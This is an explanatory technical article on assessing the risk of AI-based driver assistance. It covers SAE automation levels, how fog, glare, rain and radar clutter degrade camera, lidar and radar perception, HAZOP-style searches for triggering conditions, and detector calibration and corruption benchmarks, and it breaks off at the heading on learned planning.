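# Sensor disturbances and model failures in AI-based driver assistance: assessing the risk when the driver does not step in

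## What driver assistance systems do and what they leave to the driver

An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) helps a person drive or does part of the driving, while that person stays responsible for all of it. It senses the road with cameras, radar and sometimes lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and it controls the steering, brakes and accelerator. It uses machine-learning models to interpret what the sensors detect. These models learn to recognise cars and lane markings from large numbers of examples rather than from rules written by engineers, and they are sometimes wrong. Fog, glare, dirt on a lens or an unfamiliar scene can cause a dangerous error, and the driver may then be the last safeguard.

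Such systems are now common. In July 2026, China's industry ministry said 70.5 percent of passenger vehicles had combined steering and speed assistance, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The figure probably covers newly sold cars, not all cars on the road.

### Brief interventions and sustained control

Some assistance systems intervene only in specific situations. Automatic emergency braking may do nothing for months and then brake hard because a collision looks imminent. Lane keeping assistance briefly corrects the steering when the car drifts towards a marking. Between interventions, the driver drives as in any other car.

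Other systems work all the time. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and, behind a slower vehicle, a chosen gap. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. With both engaged, the car can follow the road and the traffic for long stretches. Hands-off versions also let the driver release the wheel, but only under set conditions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, 2026) gives the example of divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. Versions for city streets also stop at traffic lights and turn at junctions. As long as the system requires supervision, the person behind the wheel is still the driver, even when the system does all the steering, accelerating and braking.

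The line between momentary and sustained action comes from SAE International, an association of engineers whose document J3016 sets out the levels of driving automation. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), classifies only systems that do some or all of the driving on a sustained basis. It excludes automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance because their momentary interventions do not change the driver's role. The previous edition (2021) also places conventional cruise control at Level 0, because this system holds a speed without responding to anything on the road.

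In that edition, SAE International rejects the term ADAS as too broad for technical definitions. That is fair for classifying features, but the broad term is useful for assessing risk because the two families can depend on the same perception software. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a single early stage of sensor processing that supplies adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and emergency braking. In a car built this way, a disturbance that prevents the cruise control from detecting a vehicle ahead may also disable the emergency brake meant to back it up.

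The consequences of failing to detect an obstacle depend on the system, though. If emergency braking fails to detect one, the driver is no worse off than in a car without the system, unless they had come to rely on it. Cruise control keeps the car moving towards an undetected obstacle at the same speed.

### Level 2 and who watches the road

J3016 defines six levels of driving automation. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment rather than to the car, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip.

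| Level | What the engaged feature does | What remains for the person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly, if at all | All of the driving |
| 1 | Controls steering or speed | The rest of the driving, and constant supervision |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed | Watching the road, responding to what the feature misses, and constant supervision |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Taking over after an alert or an obvious vehicle malfunction |
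| 4 | Drives under defined conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop unaided | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Nothing |

SAE divides driving in traffic into subtasks: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. Watching and responding are together called object and event detection and response (OEDR). The 2021 edition formally defines a Level 2 system as one that continuously controls steering and speed within its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for). The definition includes the expectation that "the driver completes the OEDR subtask and supervises the driving automation system".

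At Level 2, the driver is responsible for detecting objects and responding to them, but the system must also detect some objects to keep its distance from the car in front. SAE International calls this ability limited because there are events that the system cannot recognise or respond to, and the driver has to handle those. The driver does not know exactly which events these are. An owner's manual can warn of fog and low sun, but it cannot list the particular vehicles that the camera will miss.

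The 2026 edition introduced new short descriptions of the levels. It describes Level 2, previously labelled "Partial Driving Automation", as driver support for steering and speed, with the driver supervising continually and intervening when needed. SAE International cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions, but they put more emphasis on the driver. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), written for the public, already stated that you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

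Level 2 leaves more to the driver than Level 3 does. A Level 3 system monitors the road and its own performance. When it reaches a limit, it alerts the person in the driver's seat and can normally keep driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over. A Level 2 driver is not supposed to wait for an alert. Features at Levels 3 and 4 also monitor the boundaries of their operational design domain and do not operate beyond them, whereas at Level 2 the driver decides whether conditions are fit for switching the system on or leaving it on. Some Level 2 products check the road before they engage, but the definition of Level 2 does not prevent a car from entering fog with the system running, even if fog lies outside the system's design domain.

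The levels describe expected roles. In an example from SAE International, someone who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. An assessor can therefore use the level to determine who should be watching the road, but can establish only by observation whether anyone is.

### From the camera frame to the brake

In a hypothetical case, a car drives along a motorway in fog at 108 km/h (30 m/s) with adaptive cruise control and lane centring switched on. Another vehicle is stopped ahead in its lane.

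The camera behind the windscreen turns the light from this scene into a grid of pixel values, and an image processor adjusts brightness and contrast and removes noise. If the camera delivers 30 frames a second, the car moves one metre between frames.

A neural network detects objects in each frame, a step where learning has most clearly replaced hand-written rules. Abbaspour and colleagues separate a low level of perception, which picks out edges, textures and simple shapes, from a high level, which combines them into objects and an understanding of the scene. The low level usually relies on a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the image. Training sets the values in those filters. The detection step typically produces a list of objects, each with a type, a position in the image, an approximate distance and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards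 entries that score below a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the stationary vehicle in the fog scores 0.4, the later steps receive no information about that vehicle.

Tracking links detections from successive frames into objects that persist and move, often with radar measurements added. The classic method is a hand-written filter that predicts where an object should appear next, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects its estimate of position and speed. Learned trackers also exist. A tracker commonly waits for a detection to recur before it treats the object as real, because otherwise the car would brake for every momentary false detection. Our car travels 5 m during a wait of five further frames.

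The planning stage determines how the car responds to the tracked objects. To stop from speed v within the distance d to a stationary obstacle, the car needs a constant deceleration of v²/2d. At 30 m/s and 100 m that is 4.5 m/s², which is firm braking. At 60 m it is 7.5 m/s², close to a full emergency stop on a dry road. Planning today is partly learned and partly rule-based. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes machine learning as a key enabler for both perception and planning, including the choice of when to accelerate or turn.

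At the end of the chain, a controller converts the requested deceleration into brake pressure. The controller is usually conventionally engineered and executes requests precisely even when they are wrong. If the planning stage outputs no braking request, the car will continue at 30 m/s even if its brakes work perfectly.

An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with a single network that turns camera images into a path or into steering and speed commands. Developers train the network largely on recordings of human driving, so engineers don't have to decide in advance what counts as an object or which details the planner needs. The network can therefore use image details that a list of boxes would discard. However, there may be no object list to inspect. In the chain above, an assessor can look at the detection step and see that the stationary vehicle scored 0.4, while in an end-to-end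 model the same error may show only as a speed that stays too high. Some designs keep an object list as a side output or put a rule-based check behind the network. This recovers part of the lost visibility, but a side output does not prove what information the network used.

### Three events that must coincide

The harm considered here occurs only when the sensors are disturbed or the scene is unlike the model's training data, the model produces a wrong output, and the driver does not correct the vehicle in time. On many foggy drives the model still detects objects correctly, and attentive drivers correct for many of its wrong detections.

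For a given hour of driving, write D for the disturbance or unfamiliar scene, W for a wrong output that matters in that situation, and N for no timely correction. The probability that all three coincide is

P(D, W, N) = P(D) × P(W | D) × P(N | D, W)

The vertical bar means "given that". This condition is easy to overlook, and ignoring it can lead to a large underestimate of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each factor is 1 in 100, so the product is one in a million. The last factor has to be the driver's failure rate in the conditions in which the model has failed, not the rate on a clear day. Fog that hides a stationary vehicle from the camera also hides it from the driver, and low sun can dazzle both. If the driver misses one such case in five, the product is twenty in a million. In this example, an assessor who treated the camera and driver as independent would underestimate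 the risk by a factor of twenty.

Speed also affects the last factor. JRC points out that at high speed a driver may have no time to take back control when the software cannot do its task reliably. In the fog case, the car travels 30 m during every second of delay.

### A broken sensor and a poor image

The fog case involves no malfunction. SAE International reserves the term "system failure" for a malfunction that stops a system from reliably doing its part, and gives the example of a steering feature that loses one of its cameras. The car displays a malfunction message and the feature switches itself off. The driver has to steer at once, but knows that the feature has failed. The definition expressly excludes temporary lapses in Level 1 and 2 features caused by limits of their design.

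Diagnostics can report a broken camera because a fault tends to leave traces in the electronics, such as an out-of-range voltage or a missing frame. A working camera in fog leaves no such traces because it still delivers complete frames on time, even though they show only grey. Software can try to assess from the image content whether the picture is still good enough to drive by, but that assessment can be wrong. A failure is silent when the system does not detect it and gives no warning.

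The underlying weakness is called a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of specification or performance that can cause a hazard without any fault in the system. The fog is the triggering condition, the circumstance on the road that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. Abbaspour and colleagues construct an example with a trigger other than weather, in which a car travels on a road beside a motorway and the perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane on a road for which the feature was never meant. In their analysis of faults, the event required no special safety measures because the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it belongs. In their analysis of insufficiencies, the same event required further assessment. The example does not show how often such mix-ups happen,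 but it does show that analysts can stop at "the driver is responsible" without asking whether the driver could have known that the feature was not meant for that road.

International standards also distinguish hazards caused by malfunctions from hazards that arise without one. ISO 26262 covers the first kind, where a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction because of design errors or random hardware faults. ISO 21448 covers the second kind, which result from functional insufficiencies or from misuse that the manufacturer could foresee. According to the scope clause published by the British standards body BSI, ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements, with a focus on machine learning.

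ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The missed vehicle in the fog therefore falls under ISO 21448, and ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to the trained model's part in the failure. If a damaged cable had blanked out the camera instead, the same collision would fall under ISO 26262.

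## Which conditions disturb the sensors

To find triggering conditions, an assessor first needs a catalogue of all possible sensor disturbances. A sensor disturbance is any condition that degrades or falsifies a sensor's data although the sensor is not broken. Examples include fog, a film of road salt and the radar of an oncoming car.

The same rain acts differently on a lens, a laser beam and a radar cover, so a list of weather types is not enough. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the problems of cameras, lidar and radar by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination. For each problem, it records the mechanism, the symptom in the data, the affected sensors and the part of the sensor where the problem acts. The paper acknowledges that it uses the word "fault" broadly. Its environmental entries correspond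 to triggering conditions under ISO 21448, while the hardware, calibration and software entries are faults in the strict sense of ISO 26262.

For driver assistance, the catalogue needs a further column on what the driver can perceive and do. It should also state how much each condition reduces range or contrast, but less has been published on this. The software that Possenti and colleagues released with their catalogue imitates faults at four levels of severity, but these levels are settings for simulated data, so an assessor cannot use them to determine by how many metres a layer of slush shortens radar range.

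### Cameras in glare, darkness and fog

Low sun can turn part of a camera image into a uniform white patch, because each pixel can hold only a limited charge during an exposure and records no more light once it is full. No later processing can recover a vehicle inside that patch. Light scattered by the lens or a dirty windscreen also spreads a pale haze over the rest of the image. Cameras combine long and short exposures to cope with scenes that contain both very bright and very dark areas, but Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, still count such scenes among those that cause difficulty for cameras but not for human vision.

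In darkness, a camera's pixels collect too little light, so random noise makes up more of the signal. A longer exposure gathers more light but smears the image, because a car driving at 30 m/s moves 30 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure.

Fog works differently again. Its droplets scatter light from the vehicle ahead out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a set of simulated driving scenes in graded fog, calculate the effect with Koschmieder's law, the standard model of contrast in fog:

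I = J · e^(−bd) + A · (1 − e^(−bd))

Here J is the brightness of the object in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance and b the extinction coefficient, a measure of how strongly each metre of fog weakens the light. Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = (J − A) · e^(−bd). The object is visible because its brightness differs from that of the fog behind it, and this difference shrinks exponentially with distance.

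Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains. Setting e^(−bV) = 0.05 gives b = ln(20)/V, so b is about 0.03 per metre when visibility is 100 m. In the fog case, at 60 m from the stationary vehicle, e^(−0.03 × 60) = e^(−1.8), or about 17 percent, of the contrast remains.

If the fog has a pixel value of 200 and the vehicle has a value of 40 in clear air, the difference of 160 shrinks to 8 at 100 m and to 26 at 60 m. The vehicle is still faintly present in the image at 60 m, but a network trained mostly on clear scenes may or may not detect it. The car covers the 40 m between those two points in 1.3 seconds.

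The calculation assumes uniform fog in daylight and an unlit object, but real fog is patchy. At night, the car's own headlights brighten the fog in front of the camera, which reduces contrast further. The tail lights of the vehicle ahead can remain visible well beyond the distance at which its body disappears, so a stopped vehicle without lights is the worst case for both the camera and the driver.

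### Lidar and its own echoes

The same fog weakens lidar's signal more because its light has to travel out and back. This doubles the exponent, so the returning signal falls to e^(−2bd) of its strength in clear air. With b at 0.03 per metre for both sensors, the losses compare as follows.

| Distance to the vehicle | Camera contrast left | Lidar signal left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 41% | 17% |
| 60 m | 17% | 2.7% |
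| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% |

These percentages are not detection rates, because a lidar with spare power can still register a weak echo, particularly from a number plate or a reflector. But fog droplets close to the sensor also reflect light back to it. In the simulation that Panwar and colleagues use, a droplet echo replaces the real object's echo if it is stronger, and the lidar then reports a false point in mid-air, nearer than the vehicle, instead of the real one.

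Measurements in actual fog are consistent with this. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) reports that the error in measured distance grew with the target's distance and shrank with better visibility and more reflective targets. Some of these targets stood only 15 m from the sensor, in visibilities of 40 and 80 m. The results therefore support the direction of the effect but give no usable figure for a dark car at 60 m.

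Rain and snow also produce echoes. The heavier the rain, the more drops appear in the data, and software that does not filter them may take them for an obstacle, according to *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), a work on lasers that treats driving only as an application. Spray behind a truck is harder to filter than rain because it forms a dense cloud that moves at about the height and speed of a vehicle. Possenti and colleagues note that the water layer on a wet road absorbs laser energy, so echoes from the road surface go missing. They also list crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up pulses from another car's lidar.

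### Radar in rain, clutter and traffic

Fog hardly affects radar. Automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm, while fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, far too small to scatter such waves noticeably. Panwar and colleagues therefore left the radar data in their foggy scenes unchanged. The physics justifies that choice, but good radar results on their dataset are not evidence that radar works in fog, because they assumed this when they simulated the scenes.

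Raindrops are large enough to disturb radar, and so can water, slush and mud on the radome, the plastic cover in front of the antenna. Range falls less than signal strength because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. For example, if a hypothetical wet film lets half the power through in each direction, a quarter of the echo remains, and the range falls to the fourth root of a quarter, or about 71 percent of its original value. A radar that detected a car at 150 m would then detect it at about 106 m. A thick layer of wet snow can block the radar entirely.

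Radar has more trouble identifying what caused an echo. From a car moving at 30 m/s, a stationary vehicle appears to approach at 30 m/s, but so do bridges, sign gantries and crash barriers. Engineers call these unwanted echoes clutter. Many automotive radars measure height poorly, so a gantry above the lane can resemble a car in it. To keep cruise control from braking for bridges, developers have often made it give little weight to echoes from stationary objects. In the fog case, the radar may therefore receive a clear echo from the stopped vehicle, but the software may discard it as clutter.

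Ghost targets arise when a radar signal bounces off a barrier or tunnel wall on its way to or from a real vehicle. The detour lengthens the signal's path and changes its direction of arrival, so the radar reports a second vehicle where there is none. Other cars' radars can also interfere. Their signals travel only one way and weaken only with the square of the distance, so even a distant transmitter can drown out a faint echo, whether accidentally or deliberately.

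### Ultrasonic sensors at close range

Ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers time the echo of a short sound pulse. They matter for parking and manoeuvring, but they reach only a few metres. The car in the fog case covers that distance in a fraction of a second, so these sensors are irrelevant to that case.

Ice or mud on the vibrating surface of an ultrasonic sensor damps the pulse. Compressed air from a truck's brakes can mask the echo, thick clothing absorbs sound, and a slanted surface deflects it away from the sensor. Temperature also shifts the reading because sound travels about 7 percent faster at 30 °C than at −10 °C. Without correction, that difference changes a measured distance of 2 m by about 15 cm.

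*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates ultrasonic sensors "moderate" in bad weather, cameras and lidar "poor", and radar "very good". These grades are too coarse for an assessor, because radar performs very well in fog but not when wet snow is caked on the sensor.

### What the driver can make up for

Two conditions on the car itself can disturb its sensors: contamination and misalignment. Dirt, ice and insects on a sensor's window create blind patches or weaken the signal. A blind patch moves with the car, so it affects the same part of every frame. The wipers usually clean the glass in front of the windscreen camera, but most radar covers have no wiper. Replacing the windscreen or repairing a bumper can misalign a sensor. An error of 1 degree shifts the measured position of an object 100 m away by 1.75 m, about half the width of a lane, so the software may place a vehicle in the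 wrong lane. Possenti and colleagues class misalignment as a calibration fault under ISO 26262, but the assessor should still list it as a sensor disturbance, because it can occur when the sensor's electronics are working correctly.

The table compares how the disturbances affect the sensors with what the driver can do. For fog, rain, dust, deposits and interference, the entries on cameras, lidar and radar are based on Possenti and colleagues. The entries on the driver are based on ordinary driving experience and do not include success rates.

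| Disturbance | Sensors affected | What an attentive driver does | Where the driver struggles too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, headlight glare | Camera, to a lesser degree lidar | Shades the eyes, slows down, follows the road edge | Glare hides the same part of the road |
| Darkness | Camera | Uses main beam, slows to suit the lit stretch | Dark, unlit objects appear late |
| Fog | Camera, lidar | Slows down, infers the hidden road from markings and tail lights | Distance and closing speed are hard to judge |
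| Rain and spray | Camera, lidar, radar | Uses the wipers, drops back from trucks | Spray can blot out the view for seconds |
| Dust and smoke | Camera, lidar, radar | Slows before entering the cloud | The view can vanish suddenly |
| Dirt, ice or snow on a sensor | All four | Cleans the car, looks past a dirty patch on the windscreen | A covered radar is invisible from the driver's seat |
| Misalignment | Camera, lidar, radar | May notice odd steering or late braking | The road ahead gives no clue |
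| Radar clutter and ghost targets | Radar | Recognises a bridge as a bridge | Nothing shows which echo the software will believe |
| Interference from other vehicles | Lidar, radar, ultrasonic | Drives by sight as usual | People cannot perceive the signals |

Slowing down is the driver's main defence in fog. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road can stop within 100 m from 90 km/h, but a dark object is only just visible at that distance. To stop within 60 m, the driver has to be travelling at no more than about 65 km/h. The car in our example is travelling at 108 km/h. Someone driving manually might ease off the accelerator without much thought, but with cruise control on, slowing down takes a deliberate act.

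The conditions in the last three rows do not impair the driver's view. On a clear winter day with slush on the radar cover, an attentive driver can easily see the stopped vehicle. The danger is that the driver sees no reason to distrust the car. In fog, the driver sees little but has good reason to be wary.

Some conditions impair several sensors and the driver at once. Within a few minutes, wet snow can cover the radar, blur the windscreen, cause false lidar echoes and hide the lane markings. Possenti and colleagues put such combinations in a separate category because their joint effect can exceed the sum of the separate effects. An assessor should therefore list wet snow as one event with four effects rather than as four independent faults.

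### From guidewords to triggering conditions

A second search works back from errors that would be dangerous to their possible causes, whereas the catalogue starts from the causes. Molloy and McDermid adapted this search from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which engineers go through a plant's pipework and ask what would happen if each flow increased, decreased or stopped. They examine the pieces of information that a perception system passes on instead of flows in pipes.

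The proposed method uses ten guidewords: "no or not", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "other than", "reverse", "early", "late" and "intermittent". It adds "intermittent" to the classical set to cover objects that the system detects, loses and detects again. The analysts describe a scenario, choose a function and one of the quantities it relies on, and apply each guideword in turn. For each resulting deviation, they record the hazard, the driving situation, the consequences, the possible causes and any safety requirement that follows.

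One of Molloy and McDermid's worked examples is a radar-based adaptive cruise control. Applying the guideword "not" to the distance to the vehicle ahead gives the deviation that the radar reports no distance. The car then cannot track the vehicle ahead and may hit it on a motorway. Molloy and McDermid list four causes: a malfunctioning radar, wrong interpretation of its data, a value out of range, and environmental factors that degrade the data.

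"Environmental factors" is too vague to test, so the assessor now returns to the catalogue and looks up which disturbances can make a radar lose a vehicle. Slush on the cover, heavy rain and interference qualify. Fog does not, though it would if the same function relied on a camera. "Wrong interpretation" leads to the discarded stationary echo. The assessor then adds the scene and, where possible, a threshold. The resulting triggering conditions might read:

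- Visibility of 100 m or less, an unlit stationary vehicle in the lane, and a set speed of 108 km/h, in a car that relies on its camera to confirm stationary objects.
- Slush on the radar cover that cuts the range below the stopping distance, while the windscreen stays clear.
- A vehicle standing under a bridge, so that the radar software takes its echo for part of the structure.

Whether a deviation is worth recording depends on the context. Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla whose display showed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, which they consider unlikely to be hazardous, and another that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. The second error could make a car slow down for no visible reason and lead to a rear-end collision.

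Their tables are a good starting point, but copying them would carry over several mistakes. For the distance to the vehicle ahead, they cover only five of the ten guidewords and omit "late", which fits the fog case best. If the software first reports the stopped vehicle at 50 m, the report is correct but comes so late that the car needs to brake at 9 m/s² to stop in time. The same rows list environmental factors as a cause only under "not", although rain or interference can also make an echo come and go. The table for emergency braking lists braking too early as the effect of an overestimated distance, but the car would actually brake too late. A second analyst would probably catch such mistakes.

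### Judging whether the list is complete enough

No assessor can prove that a list of triggering conditions is complete, and ISO 21448 allows for this. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), the standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, based on whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not, and aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Only the known ones can appear on the list, so the assessor has to estimate how much risk remains from the unknown ones.

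The simplest omissions from a list of disturbances can be found with a grid that has a row for each sensor and a column for each stage of the signal's path: the object, the air, the sensor's window, the sensor and its processing. Every cell needs an entry or a reason for having none. Comparing the list with an independent catalogue also helps, provided the assessor checks the catalogue's scope. For example, Possenti and colleagues exclude ultrasonic sensors, so a list copied from theirs would be incomplete for every parking function.

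Severity needs the same scrutiny, because a tick beside "fog" doesn't show how dense the fog was. Foggy Cityscapes, an established set of street images with simulated fog, has visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m, all clearer than the fog case. Panwar and colleagues include visibilities down to 50 m, but their scenes contain no annotated pedestrians or two-wheelers. Combinations add further work, since the nine disturbances in the table above form 36 pairs. An assessor can dismiss many of these pairs, but not those with a common cause, such as low sun and a salt-streaked windscreen on a winter morning.

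Road data provide an independent check on the catalogue, which is incomplete if test drives keep producing disturbances it lacks. By the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next disturbance is of a type not yet seen is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of disturbances recorded. With 400 recorded disturbances and 8 types that occurred only once, roughly 2 percent of future disturbances would be of new types. The estimate holds only if future driving resembles the test drives. Test drives confined to summer, for example, could yield a very low figure even though they never recorded slush on the radar. The estimate also does not distinguish between harmless and lethal new types.

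## How learned functions fail and what the vehicle then does

At 60 m, the fog leaves about 17 percent of the stopped vehicle's contrast in the camera image. Whether the car brakes depends on how its detector responds to that faint shape. No engineer has specified how the detector should respond to an image unlike any of its training examples.

### Three forms of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Sensor disturbances produce one form, degraded input, in which the scene is familiar but the data are poor. Even if the stopped vehicle in the fog is the most common car on the market, its pixel values differ from those of the cars in the training images. Another form is a new kind of object, such as a truck lying on its side or a trailer loaded with traffic lights, which can appear in a good image. A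 third is new surroundings, which put familiar objects where the training data rarely had them or change the road itself, as when yellow lines cross white ones at roadworks.

An assessor can create degraded input by adding fog to existing labelled images, because the labels remain correct. New objects and surroundings require new recordings or simulated scenes, and someone has to think of them first. Neither slush on a radar cover nor an overturned truck in plain view gives the driver a reason to distrust the car.

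Patel and colleagues distinguish between a lack of robustness, where a model responds inconsistently to similar inputs, and a lack of generalisation, where it responds unpredictably to new events. Fog is mostly a problem of robustness and the overturned truck is mostly one of generalisation, though the boundary is not sharp.

Adding disturbed images to the training data gives limited protection against new kinds of disturbance. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) cite earlier experiments in which image-recognition networks trained on several kinds of distortion still performed poorly on new kinds. A developer who trains a model on simulated fog therefore cannot assume that it will also handle spray.

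Rare conditions also carry little weight in training, because training reduces the average error over all examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one frame in 1,000 shows fog and that a detector misses half the vehicles in fog but only 1 percent elsewhere. Its overall miss rate is 1.05 percent. Eliminating all misses in fog would lower that rate by only 0.05 percentage points, although the detector misses 50 percent of vehicles whenever the driver is in fog.

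### Why a wrong model can stay confident

The confidence score attached to a detection comes from the network itself. For each candidate object, the network computes a raw score z for every class it knows. Many detectors convert these with the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Raw scores of 5 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "background" give the car a confidence of 0.98. If the scores double to 10, 2 and 0, the confidence rises above 0.999. The formula doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training data, so a strange image that happens to produce a large raw score for one class can receive a high confidence. The confidences of the known classes must add up to 1, so the detector has to assign an unknown kind of object to one of them. If it chooses "background", it reports no object, possibly with high confidence.

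Calibration is the agreement between confidence and success. A detector is calibrated if, among all detections with confidence p, a fraction p is correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

To check whether confidence scores match actual accuracy, engineers sort detections into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct detections. The average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Suppose 1,000 detections score about 0.9. In clear weather, if 900 of them are real vehicles, the gap is about zero. In fog, if only 600 are real, the gap is about 0.3, even with the same scores. Good calibration on clear roads therefore does not guarantee good calibration in fog.

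Perfect calibration would not prevent the failure in the fog case either. If the stopped vehicle scores 0.4 and the model is calibrated, then four in ten faint shapes with that score are real vehicles. With a threshold of 0.5, the software discards all ten. The failure then comes from the threshold, which a developer set at 0.5 to keep the car from braking for the other six.

### Errors in the list of objects

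If the detector misses an object (a false negative), the planning stage never receives it. The detector can also report an object that is not there (a false positive) and pass it on to planning. If it finds an object but assigns it the wrong class, the error matters when later software treats classes differently. For example, that software may treat a truck labelled as a bridge as part of the landscape.

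A position error puts the object in the wrong lane or at the wrong distance. A simple camera method estimates distance from how far below the horizon a vehicle touches the road. For a camera 1.4 m above a flat road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this point is 23 pixels below the horizon at 60 m and 20 pixels below it at 70 m. If the camera car pitches by 0.2 degrees, the image shifts by 3.5 pixels and the estimate changes by roughly 10 m. Production systems combine several cues to reduce this error, but fog weakens many of those cues.

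A track is lost when the detector stops detecting a vehicle for a while and the tracker either drops the object or treats it as a new one if it is detected again. The estimate of the object's speed then starts from scratch, and the planner needs that estimate to distinguish a stopped vehicle from a slow one.

Developers can move the detection threshold so that the detector misses fewer objects but reports more false ones. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. *Harmonizing Generative AI and ISO 26262 for Safe and Intelligent ADAS Systems* (Jain, 2026) compared conventional radar perception with a version that added a learned component, using the driving simulator CARLA. In adverse conditions, the learned version had better recall and a better F1 score, which combines recall with precision, but it also produced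 moderately more false positives. In a car with automatic emergency braking, each false positive could cause a hard stop in front of following traffic.

### What corruption benchmarks measure

A corruption benchmark applies artificial disturbances to labelled images and measures how much accuracy a detector keeps. Michaelis and colleagues built the best-known early one for object detection in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, digital artefacts and weather) to three public image sets, each at five levels of severity. Their summary measure is the mean performance under corruption:

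mPC = (1/N_c) · Σ_c [ (1/N_s) · Σ_s P(c,s) ]

P(c,s) is the detector's performance under corruption c at severity s. There are 15 corruptions (N_c) and 5 severity levels (N_s), so mPC is a plain average of 75 results. Performance means average precision, which summarises precision over the range of recall and is 100 for a perfect detector. The relative performance under corruption, rPC, is mPC divided by the performance on clean images.

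Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, kept 60.4 percent of its clean performance on the fairly simple photographs of PASCAL VOC. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects, its score fell from 36.4 to 12.2, about a third of its clean performance. The Cityscapes result is the relevant one for driving because distant vehicles are also small objects. Michaelis and colleagues also observe that added snow made detectors miss objects that people could still see clearly, so an attentive driver could catch such errors.

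The relative measure can mislead. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the strongest detector in the comparison kept 64.7 percent of its score under corruption, while Faster R-CNN kept 50.2 percent. Yet both lost about 18 points, with the stronger detector dropping from 50.6 to 32.7 and Faster R-CNN from 36.3 to 18.2. The stronger detector kept a larger share because it started from a higher score. Michaelis and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the part of the network that encodes the image. Except for blur, corruption lowered scores by a roughly fixed amount.

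Averaging over severities can also mislead. A hypothetical detector that scores 34, 32, 28, 14 and 2 at the five fog levels has a mean of 22, which looks tolerable, but it detects almost nothing in the densest fog. An assessor who knows that the system must work in visibility down to 100 m should use the result for that fog density instead of the mean.

Still images also cannot show whether misses cluster in time. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) contains 600 corrupted video clips, made by applying 12 camera degradations at five severities to ten clean ones. Researchers can therefore compare the same drive frame by frame with and without the disturbance. Ten original clips cover few situations, though, so the collection is better for studying disturbances than for studying new objects or places.

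### Detectors that combine camera and lidar

A second sensor should help when the first degrades, and recent experiments measure by how much. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that combines camera images and lidar points in a shared view from above. They used nuScenes, a set of city drives recorded with six cameras and a lidar, and did not retrain the detector for bad conditions. They blurred parts of each camera image, using the shapes of real dirt patches, and deleted lidar points at random.

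With the camera alone, mean average precision fell from 35.6 to 20.9 under moderate soiling. With the lidar alone, it fell from 64.7 to 34.1, but only when a large share of the points was deleted. The combined detector fell from 68.5 to 65.7 when dirt covered the cameras, but to 50.1 when the lidar degraded, so it had evidently learned to rely mainly on the lidar. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) similarly reports that all the camera-lidar detectors tested lost significantly more accuracy from corrupted lidar data than from corrupted camera data.

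The drop from 68.5 to 65.7 is reassuring about a dirty lens but not about fog, because Kumar and colleagues degraded one sensor at a time, while fog weakens both. Deleting lidar points at random also differs from fog, which removes distant echoes first and adds false ones near the sensor. The test protocol in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) is closer to real fog. Its simulated fog degrades the images, removes lidar points according to distance and weakens the remaining echoes, and its simulated snow adds false points. Results from tests that degrade both sensors together deserve more weight for fog.

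Many cars with Level 2 assistance have no lidar, so the camera-only result, a loss of about 41 percent, is the closer comparison for them. Such a car may also have a radar, which helps if its software does not discard echoes from stationary objects.

### Learned planning and end-to-end models

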